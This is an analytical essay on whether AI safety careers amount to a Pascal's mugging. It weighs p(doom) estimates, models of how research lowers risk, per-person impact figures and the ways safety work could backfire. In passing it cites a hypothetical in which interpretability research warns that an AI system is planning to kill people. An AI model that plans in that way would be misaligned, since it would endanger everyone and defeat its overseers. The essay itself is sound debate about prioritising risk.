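The reader who brought up Pascal's mugging thought people had been right to dismiss the comparison when it was about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which isn't small. But the reader called the comparison "entirely appropriate" if the probability of averting the catastrophe was as small as Yudkowsky suggested. Thornley drew the same distinction four years later with his coin toss between heaven and hell.

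A forecast of near-certain doom limits what work can achieve. Suppose p(doom) is 99.9% after counting everything that people in the field will do. Without their work, it could be at most 100%, so all of them together have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting doom. This limit applies only to efforts the forecast already includes, not to other things humanity could try.

Yudkowsky defends small donations by arguing that a tiny chance of making a difference is not a Pascal's mugging when the whole project has a decent chance of success. This defence doesn't work if, as MIRI forecasts, doom is nearly certain. When somebody in the discussion asked whether voting was a Pascal's mugging too, the reply was that a voter belongs to a group with a fairly large chance of changing the result, and that an AI safety worker is in the same position if some organisation will probably solve the problem.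 If it is extremely unlikely that anybody will, then "the whole coordinated effort is being Pascal-Mugged".

One defender of the post replied by quoting Yudkowsky's old rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts, and asked how low the odds would have to be before humanity should give up. The defender agreed that the odds could be that low, since raising the chance of survival from one to five in 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> would obviously not be worth hard work. But the defender thought 1 in 100, though dire, was far too high a chance to abandon.

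The objector suggested ignoring any probability so low that we would expect an event that extreme less than once in human history. For something on the scale of AI alignment, that came to about 1 in 1,000, and the objector offered to withdraw the complaint if the chance of success was still above 1%. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* sets the threshold at 1 in a million. The objector's rule makes some sense, because taking long shots works reliably only for someone who can take enough of them. But the 1 in 1,000 figure depends on a guess about how many gambles of this size humanity will get.

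The objector also calculated that spending $10 billion to lower the chance of ten billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. The objector considered this worse value than giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, at least for people who don't count the lives of those who would never be born. But this objection is about cost. If the same reduction cost $1 billion, it would save lives at $1,000 each, even though the work would be no more likely to prevent the deaths.

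Another reader asked whether people should work on other threats to humanity instead, since we have a better chance of averting those. That wouldn't help much if doom from AI is nearly certain. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone and a pandemic has a separate 10% chance. Eliminating the pandemic risk would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.9% to 1%.

### Two models of how work lowers the risk

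Whether the missing premise is true depends on how the effect of work changes as p(doom) rises. On Yudkowsky's measure, a given amount of work shifts the log-odds of survival by some small amount *d*, wherever they start. Writing *p* for p(doom) and using natural logarithms,

log-odds of survival = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

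chance of averting doom ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)*d*

This is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The alternative is that work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the fraction is *f*,

chance of averting doom = *fp*

The table gives *d* a value of 0.1 and *f* a value of 5%, which makes the two models agree at 50%.

| p(doom) | Reduction if work shifts the log-odds by 0.1 | Reduction if work removes 5% of the risk |
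|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.5 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.9 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.1 percentage points | 4.95 percentage points |

A higher p(doom) makes safety work more likely to avert doom on the second model, but only up to 50% on the first. On the first model, someone who raises their p(doom) from 50% to 99% should think the same work is about 25 times less likely to make the difference.

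Assuming that a remedy removes a fixed fraction of the risk makes sense for a single danger when the remedy works equally well however likely the danger is. A spacecraft that can deflect half of all asteroids removes half the risk whether the chance of an impact is 1% or 99%. AI would be like this if p(doom) were high mainly because companies were neglecting some precaution that would work.

The log-odds model fits better when survival needs several things to go right. In an example from Yudkowsky's post, research on the inner workings of AI might give someone at DeepMind a speculative warning that a system is planning to kill people. But nobody there would know how to build a system that wasn't, and management would carry on because other companies were close behind. Suppose survival requires a warning, a remedy and restraint by competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance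 of getting all three is 1 in 1,000. Doubling the chance of a warning raises it to 2 in 1,000, which is one bit of dignity but only a tenth of a percentage point. If the remedy and the restraint were already certain, the same research would add ten percentage points.

We can't check either model against a record of past extinctions, so the choice between them depends on why a forecaster expects doom. Someone who thinks the technical problem is nearly impossible should expect little from another technical researcher, while someone who expects doom because hardly anyone is trying has reason to expect more. Yudkowsky gave both reasons but put more weight on the difficulty. He wrote that in a field like this, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice.

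A reader who isn't sure that Yudkowsky is right need not be as pessimistic as he is about the value of the work. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 99% or 50%, then on the log-odds model the work lowers it by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, or 1.3 on average. Almost all of that average comes from the possibility that he is wrong. You can give that possibility its proper weight, here one half, without pretending that it is certain, as the people with desperate schemes do.

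### How a high risk can shrink the stake

So far the stake has stayed the same while p(doom) changed. A reader of the essay that compared extinction to free ice cream pointed out that this can't be right for people who count future generations. The reader said that when critics bring up Pascal, they often mean the tiny probability that septillions of people will ever live. The more likely we are to die out soon, the smaller that probability gets. Balfour's Pascal used the same idea when he divided the value of his pint by a hundred because humanity would almost certainly die out from some other cause.

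The philosopher David Thorstad worked out the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in each. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as a century begins. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives the century, which is worth *v*, and then faces exactly the same prospects again:

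*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*)

Rearranging gives *v* + *V* = *v*/*r*. This is the stake, because it is what humanity gets if it survives this century and loses if it doesn't. Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. Its chance of averting extinction is *fr*, so

value of the action = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk has dropped out. A higher *r* means that the action is more likely to prevent an extinction, but also that the survivors have less to look forward to, and the two effects cancel exactly. Here is the result for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk:

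| Risk per century | Chance of averting extinction | Stake | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 20% | 2% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 90% | 9% | about 1.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

A tenth of a century of human life is an enormous benefit, but not an astronomical one. Even an action that removes all of this century's risk can't be worth more than *v*. Thorstad considers an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. If ten billion people live in a century, this action is worth a hundredth of a life, and he notes that lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

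The calculation assumes a fixed fraction, which is the more favourable model for safety work when the risk is high. In the log-odds model, the chance of averting extinction is *r*(1 − *r*)*d*, so with the same stake the work is worth (1 − *r*)*dv*. If *d* is 0.1, that is 0.08*v* at a risk of 20% and 0.001*v* at 99%.

Thorstad tried several changes to the model. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%. So future growth makes the work more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. In another version, even an action that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of *v* if the starting risk was 20%.

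The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if we get through it. Thorstad agrees that this could restore an astronomical stake, but only if the period is short and the later risk is tiny. For a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, he calculates that removing a tenth of this century's risk has the following value:

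| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares the left-hand column to a weekend in which you have a 20% chance of dying each day, followed by a long, happy life if you survive. You would go to great lengths to reduce the danger. If the same daily risk lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

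The length of the dangerous period matters even more for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If the risk during that period is 99% per century instead of 20%, and it later falls to 0.01%, a one-century period makes cutting the risk by a tenth worth about 990*v*. If a second, equally dangerous century follows, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth only about 10*v*. The stakes can therefore be astronomical even when catastrophe is nearly certain, but only if no similar danger follows.

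Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither gives much detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity among nations, for example, would make governments care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so preventing extinction would become less than seven times as important to them, which is far short of the increase the argument needs.

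Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a short dangerous period. His main objection is that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI capable of taking over the Earth.

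These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted. But Thorstad leaves out the most important argument here, that AI itself might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that this argument raises too many questions for one paper. Anyone who relies on it needs civilisation to do more than survive the first dangerous AI, since a remaining risk of 0.01% per century would end civilisation after about 10,000 centuries on average.

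The argument also leaves the stakes for people alive today in place. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to the present population alone. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving eight billion people still saves eight million lives in expectation, if another disaster isn't about to kill the same people. A pessimist who makes the case this way doesn't have to rely on a very large and uncertain number of future lives, which is what made the case look like a mugging to the reader of the ice cream essay.

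### Doom unless everyone stops

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares are no less pessimistic about AI than Yudkowsky was in 2022. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). Soares was slightly more cautious in an interview with Persuasion, calling this the most likely outcome.

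Yet on the book's website, the answer to *Is the situation hopeless?* begins with "No" and calls this "a fight we can win". The book's forecast is conditional, and its authors want to prevent the condition from being met. Soares argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), and MIRI now prioritizes policy and communications over research.

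It helps to split p(doom) in two:

p(doom) = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance that it then kills everyone

Suppose the chance that anyone builds superintelligence is 90% and the chance of doom if they do is 99%, so that p(doom) is about 89%. Technical research that doubled the chance of a good outcome from superintelligence, from 1% to 2%, would lower p(doom) by 0.9 percentage points. A campaign that cut the chance of anyone building it from 90% to 85% would lower p(doom) by about five points. The fixed-fraction model is the right one for that campaign, and MIRI's near-certainty that superintelligence would lead to doom makes a halt more valuable.

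How likely a halt is is a separate question, and a halt also needs many things to go right. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world a year or so later. A ban therefore has to cover everyone. If ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did so would be about 35%. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement, for which the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent. It expresses doubt about whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but describes stopping as realistic if they do.

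A ban would also have to end somehow. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that monitoring can't last forever and that humanity will need another way out, and suggests that making humans smarter could help to solve the alignment problem. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have a 60% chance of lasting a century but only an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. Without a way out, a ban would turn a short dangerous period into a long one, although the people alive today would still gain from the delay.

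The site's questions about how to stop AI don't mention Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had already disclaimed "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk in 2013, and regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun to use it for any appeal with high stakes. His advice to look for a project with a better chance was hard to follow in the spring of 2022, when he thought every plan was close to hopeless. The campaign for a halt fits that advice much better, since he and Soares call a halt "genuinely doable" and don't ask anyone to fight for a one in a million chance. But they need evidence about governments to show that a halt is doable, and their reasons for expecting superintelligence to kill everyone can't provide it.

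## One career in AI safety among thousands

Hardly anyone considering work on AI safety could bring about a halt alone. Most would join a field that already has a thousand or more people. They can agree that p(doom) is high, and even that the field as a whole can lower it, and still doubt that one more person makes any difference.

### A team of five

Robert Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, asked critics to drop the comparison. Most people who work on the problem, he wrote, think they have a low but real chance of affecting the outcome. He compared them to a voter in an election, to an extra researcher who might bring forward a cure for malaria, and to an extra person helping to contain Ebola. He then set out what somebody in the field might believe:

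- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that the safety problem can be solved if people work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who spent their working lives on it would raise the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team's chance of making the difference is the first number multiplied by the last, and each member gets a fifth of it:

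10% × 0.3% = 0.03%

0.03% ÷ 5 = 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000

Wiblin meant this as an illustration, and said it was completely reasonable to find the numbers far too optimistic. He also saw strong arguments for waiting, and for doubting that anyone can tell whether today's work helps or harms. He was annoyed that people said "Pascal's mugging" instead of making those arguments. His calculation leaves out the number of lives at stake, so it can't be relying on a vast payoff to make up for a tiny probability.

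The critics had some excuse for their view. One reader replied by quoting a recent *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom. According to the profile, Bostrom reasoned that if there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, then lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth more than all the people now alive. Another commenter answered that Bostrom probably put the field's chance of success above 1% and that this arithmetic was a fallback for arguing with people who think the work will almost certainly fail, but advised against using it even then.

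Two of Wiblin's inputs now look out of date. He thought the team's effect was plausible because its five people would have added 20% to the world's effort, which implies a field of about 25. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, so five more would add 0.5%. If their effect shrinks in proportion, each person's chance falls to about 1 in 670,000. But his 10% figure for superintelligence within a century is very low, and raising it to 90% brings each person's chance back up to about 1 in 74,000.

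This is the chance of making a superintelligence safer, which equals the chance of averting doom only if an unsafe one would be fatal.

Wiblin had been more cautious in an earlier post, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance 10 to 100 times smaller, which works out at between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

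### Two estimates from 2026

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) set out to be as sceptical as possible. Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety and starting a business to give away the profits. Hazem assumes that p(doom) is 0.75% and that each doubling of the total research effort removes 5% of the risk. Hazem also assumes that AI with general human-level abilities will end the career around 2033, after 3.6 working years. Beginners produce less than their seniors, so those years count as 1.7 researcher-years, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. Hazem finds that the career would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000.

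That is 3,400 lives. Hazem counts 90 billion people as at stake, most of them not yet born, so the career's implied chance of averting doom is 3,400 in 90 billion, or about 1 in 26 million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the career saves about 300 lives and is worth $1.2 million in donations.

The 0.75% turned out to be a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, but one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, suspects that other numbers are wrong too and now endorses the article only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Correcting the 0.75% alone makes the chance 33 times higher, or about 1 in 800,000. The result depends just as heavily on the 5% per doubling, which Hazem took from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum and says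 nobody has measured.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from the same month, gives a low estimate and a median one. In the low estimate, a field of 10,000 people spends 20 years on research and has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In the median estimate, 2,500 people spend five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points. (The author thinks 1,000 to 2,000 people work in the field now.) Dividing the expected reduction in risk by the number of researchers gives each of them a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference in the low estimate and a 1 in 100,000 chance in the median one.

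| Estimate | One person's chance of averting doom | Expected lives saved, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's team of five | 1 in 17,000 | 480,000 |
| LessWrong post, median | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Hazem, with p(doom) at 25% | 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 |
| Hazem, as published | 1 in 26 million | 300 |
| LessWrong post, low | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Wiblin's earlier guess | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 8,000 to 8 |

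The highest figure is 60,000 times the lowest. All the estimates come from people sympathetic to the work, and none is based on a measurement of what safety research has achieved. Karnofsky's advice to pull rough estimates towards a sceptical prior applies to them all. But even one in a billion is far higher than the probability anyone should give to a stranger's claim to have magic powers.

Thornley argues, without any arithmetic, that an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough. He writes that the situation is "really up-in-the-air" and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them indirectly. A LessWrong commenter agreed, adding that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and that AI is not yet a partisan issue.

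A short chain of acquaintances easily gives someone a better chance than "1 in a bajillion", which was all Thornley needed for his comparison, but that chance is still low in the table. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of surviving each of four steps, which gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the president. If it then has a 1% chance of changing the president's mind, and that change has a 1% chance of averting doom, the total chance is 1 in 100 million. People who want AI companies left alone are just as close to the president, and some of them are paid lobbyists.

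One of Thornley's readers asked how high the chance of making a difference has to be before it justifies a whole career, rather than an easy precaution like wearing a seat belt. The answer depends on what else the person could do. On the LessWrong post's low estimate, a year of research saves about one life, slightly fewer than a donation of £3,000 a year is said to save. Somebody who believed that estimate would have a good reason to keep their present job and donate, whether or not AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging.

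### Why the next person may add less than the average

The figures in the table mostly come from dividing what a group achieves by the number of people in it. Suppose that 10,000 people, several times as many as work in the field now, together cut p(doom) by one percentage point. Their average share is 1% ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which is equivalent to saving about 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation. But someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much they would add as number 10,001, which may be far less than this average.

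One reason is diminishing returns. The first people in a field can choose the most promising problems, and later arrivals work on what is left. One way to model this is Hazem's assumption that each *doubling* of effort removes the same share of the risk, so that going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. If the 10,000 people in the example reached their one percentage point along a curve like this, starting from a single researcher, the next person would add the average contribution divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000 (about 9.2), which is about 870 lives instead of 8,000.

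Another reason is replaceability. If an applicant turns down a job and somebody equally good takes it, the applicant would have added nothing by accepting. Hazem guesses that 30% of a newcomer's work would otherwise not get done, and doubts that anyone can measure this. Hazem's evidence is that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable, but it could easily mean the reverse. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher will double in two years, so an employer who loses one candidate will have more to choose from.

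People also differ in how much they achieve. Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. A beginner who can't yet tell which half they will be in may reasonably use the average to estimate their own output, and leave the field if the early signs are bad, but that estimate is too high for someone who already expects to be in the lower half.

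| Who is joining | Chance of averting doom | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| An average member of the 10,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| The next person, with diminishing returns | 1 in 9 million | 870 |
| The same, if 70% of the work would get done anyway | 1 in 31 million | 260 |
| The same, for someone 0.3 times as productive as average | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

Together, the discounts reduce the estimate by a factor of about a hundred. If saving a life costs $4,000, the career in the top row does as much good as donating $32 million, and the career in the bottom row does as much as donating roughly $310,000, or $7,800 a year for 40 years. The lower figure is still a respectable result, but many people could donate that much from an ordinary salary.

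### Pilots, voters and pedestrians

It is often sensible to act on chances as small as one in 31 million. Gregory Lewis gives examples in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan for an engine failure on take-off. Lewis puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million flights. Planning for a single flight averts an even smaller risk, because a pilot who skipped it would probably cope even if an engine failed. Most people still think well of pilots who plan.

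But a career takes decades and a briefing only a few minutes, so the fairer comparison is with someone who spends their working life investigating near misses to make the next accident slightly less likely. Lewis considers such a career worthwhile. A well-designed system shouldn't rely on one person to prevent a disaster, and Lewis hopes that work on existential risk will come to resemble this work, with many people each slightly reducing an already small risk.

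Voting involves even smaller chances. Lewis cites a rule of thumb that the probability of casting the deciding vote is a number between 1 and 10, divided by the number of voters. With 100 million voters, that is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about the same as the lower rows of the table above. Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about everybody else. If electing the better candidate would benefit 300 million people by $100 each, a 1 in 30 million chance of deciding the election has an expected benefit of $1,000 across all of them.

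A commenter under Thornley's post rejected the comparison with voting. Democracy works only if most people vote, the commenter said, so each voter helps to maintain it whether or not their vote decides anything. The commenter also thought cancer research was a poor comparison, because cancer researchers make real breakthroughs every year and can tell when they have made one, while AI safety researchers find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they have.

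We can estimate a voter's chance from polls and past elections, and a pilot's from millions of flights, but the estimates for AI safety depend on guesses such as 5% per doubling. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Lewis's essay proposed that relying on such guesses is what makes a probability Pascalian. By this standard, a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction by tracking asteroids would be a good reason to act if good astronomical data supported it, but an equally small made-up number would not. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to lower the estimate when the evidence is weak and then take the lowered figure at face value.

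Lewis's approach seems better for choosing a career, because it takes into account how large the discount is. Someone who distrusts the estimate of 8,000 lives and divides it by ten is left with 800, which is still a lot. If they divide it by 10,000, they are left with less than one and should do something else. Calling the estimate Pascalian would give the same verdict in both cases.

### A bajillion wallets

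Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is above one in a million, and some theories go further and treat any probability below a threshold as zero. A threshold has strange results when it is applied to one person at a time. Wiblin's post on elections describes a project in which each person has a small probability of making it succeed. Under a threshold, it could be right for one person to refuse but for a group of 100, with about 100 times the probability, to go ahead.

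The same thing happens if we divide up time instead of people. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk over a century is only about 1 in 5 billion in any given minute. Lewis estimates that crossing the road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury each time, which is easy to ignore. But someone who did it once a day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of getting hurt. Lewis concludes that the one-in-a-million test should apply to at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk, rather than to every way.

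The philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among several mistakes in moral mathematics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). We can usually neglect a one in a million chance, he thought, but not when it would affect a very large number of people, and not when people take it very many times. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of a million to one against. Suppose that 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts, and that each part has a one in a million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. The engineers would be right about every single part, and there would be a catastrophe every ten days on average. (The numbers of reactors and parts are invented.)

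Work on AI safety meets both of Parfit's conditions, since the stake is eight billion lives and thousands of people face the same choice. If all 10,000 people in the example refuse because one in a million is too small, they lose a 1 in 100 chance of saving everybody. In discussing AI risk, *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that it can't be right for nobody to work on an important problem merely because each person's odds are low. The essay adds that people tend to call an argument a Pascal's wager when accepting its conclusion would require them to change their lives, but that nobody says this about the worry that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

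A LessWrong commenter adapted Thornley's dark alley to make the same argument. In this version, you can do a bajillion things, each as unlikely to help as handing over your wallet, but doing all of them would guarantee that everyone goes to heaven. You could picture the stranger collecting wallets from a bajillion people. The total cost is a bajillion wallets and the gain is ten bajillion souls. If you turn down each action because its probability is tiny, you do none of them and everyone goes to hell. The commenter called a worry about mugging that leads to this result "just dumb".

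In Thornley's original story, by contrast, the chances don't add up. Even if a bajillion people handed their wallets to that stranger, the probability that he saves everyone would still be one in two bajillion, because if he is lying, he is lying to all of them. To tell the cases apart, we can imagine everybody in the same position doing the same thing and see whether the total chance becomes respectable. It does for voters, and it does for AI safety workers if the field as a whole has a fair chance of lowering p(doom). But if they are all relying on one hopeless idea, more people would give up more without making success any more likely.

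### If the others don't join

The wallet example shows that a group would be foolish to let a threshold stop it. But a good plan for the group may not give each member a reason to take part. The LessWrong commenter acknowledged a difference between humanity assigning one more person to AI safety and an individual deciding to work on it. If 12,000 people volunteer for a plan that has useful work for only 10,000, the plan is still good, but the last 2,000 have no reason to leave their other jobs.

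One person's impact also depends on how contributions combine. If they simply add up, one person lowers p(doom) by one in a million whether 9,999 others join or none do. With diminishing returns, each person adds more when fewer others join. On the curve used above, the hundredth researcher lowers p(doom) by about 1 in 90,000, which is 100 times as much as the ten-thousandth does. Having few people in AI safety is therefore a reason to join, unless the work needs a large team.

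Some efforts achieve nothing until enough people take part, as when a campaign needs a certain number of supporters before a government will act. Philosophers call these triggering cases. Suppose that a campaign would lower p(doom) by one percentage point if it reached the right size, and that every size from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely to be the right one. Each supporter then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who tips the balance:

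1/10,000 × 1% = 1 in a million

The result equals the average share, which explains why people often say expected value gives everyone a reason to do their part. But the result depends on not knowing the threshold. If everybody knows the campaign needs 10,000 supporters and will get 300, the next supporter adds nothing.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden argues against the claim that every collective problem, from climate change to factory farming, is a triggering case in which doing your part maximises expected value. Some triggering cases involve infinite values, which expected value can't handle. Other collective problems are not triggering cases because they involve parity, where neither of two outcomes is better but they aren't exactly equal. Neither exception matters much for AI safety, because the stake is finite and survival is plainly better than extinction. A threshold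 known to be out of reach is a more serious problem for a would-be campaigner.

### Safety work that raises the risk

Small harms add up just as small benefits do. If 10,000 people each raise p(doom) by one in a million, together they raise it by one percentage point. The possibility of doing harm is the strongest objection to the career, and people in the field press it harder than its critics do.

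Yudkowsky commented under Hazem's article that the whole difficulty is in making the effect positive. He thinks it is very hard to have no effect, because even worthless research takes up other people's attention. Researchers can easily do harm, in his view, for instance by exaggerating their results and so encouraging people who are desperate for signs of progress. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He also suspects, less confidently, that research on making present models behave well crowds out work that would matter more for superintelligence.

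Just warning people about AI risk may also backfire. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy has relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the suggestion or say that the effect was clearly bad.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a more general argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They assume that AI will fail sooner or later, that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. Under these assumptions, safety work makes the eventual disaster worse. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If safety work has a decent chance of preventing the fatal failure, that benefit can outweigh the harm of a larger failure. And if the failure would kill everyone anyway,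 more powerful AI can't make it much worse, while delaying it gives eight billion people more years of life.

Bram Cohen has nearly the opposite complaint to Dickens. He says that organisations which work on safety without building AI act very important but have accomplished next to nothing. In a discussion under his blog post, he multiplied three things: the benefit of averting a catastrophe, the chance that one would otherwise happen (which he called small but not tiny), and the chance that certain researchers would save us (tiny). He would rather safety-minded people worked on actual AI.

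Cohen is at least arguing about the right probability. His debate opponent conceded that hardly anyone thinks the safety organisations have a highly effective plan, and instead defended coordinating to stop building AI, as a bet with at least a 5% chance of success. But Cohen offers little evidence that the chance is tiny for every safety organisation. He also recommends the kind of work that Dickens blames for speeding up AI, so they can't both be right about what a young researcher should do.

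The chance of doing harm can reduce a career's net effect on risk. Another commenter, Mo Putera, quoted to Hazem the default settings for a small AI safety project in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. So it has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the help and the harm are equally large, the possibility of harm cancels a little over two-fifths of the expected benefit. That is a large reduction, but far smaller than the hundredfold one for diminishing returns, replaceability and low productivity. If the chance that an effect is good falls from 70% to 51%, though, the net benefit is only about a twenty-fifth of what it would be without the harm, and at 50% it is zero.

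The worry about Pascal's mugging returns in a different form when a career seems about as likely to cause doom as to avert it. Suppose you put each chance at about one in a million, and each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true net effect could then lie anywhere between plus and minus 1.5 in a million. You might settle on a net benefit of one in a billion and multiply it by eight billion lives to get eight lives saved. But that one in a billion is a small difference between two much larger guesses, and a slight change to either could turn eight lives saved into eight lives lost. The career then looks worthwhile because you have multiplied an enormous stake by a probability that nobody has good reason to believe.

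Recruiting more people doesn't help with this, because they would all be adding up contributions that might be negative. Nor is it easy for people in the field to judge the matter fairly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* admits that those who have spent years on AI safety, the commenter included, are probably biased towards believing that the work helps. (S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale.)

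Dickens would advise against starting a career in AI safety unless you can explain why earlier safety work did harm and how you will avoid doing the same. He considers this more important than adjusting the inputs to a cost-effectiveness model. A good explanation could raise someone's estimate of the chance that their work helps rather than harms from 51% to 70%, which makes the work 20 times as valuable on the Rethink Priorities figures.

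## A billion dollars for a one-in-100,000 chance

One more researcher may have a one in a million chance of averting doom, or far less, but $1 billion would pay 10,000 researchers $100,000 each. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions today is how they affect the far future. The estimate is from the June 2021 working paper. The latest published version is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

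### Where the figure comes from

Greaves and MacAskill multiply two numbers. The first is p(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence. They found that experts tend to put it at 1–10%, and they chose 0.1% over the coming century as a very cautious figure. The second is the share of that risk that $1 billion would avert, which they put at 1% or more.

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

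This estimate answers the question that a high p(doom) leaves open, because it includes the probability that the money prevents a doom that would otherwise come. But surveys support only the 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they don't derive the 1% from anything. They do point out that the field was tiny. The only major foundation focused on it was spending less than $30 million a year, so $1 billion was more than 30 years of its spending. The field has grown since then, so the next billion may achieve less.

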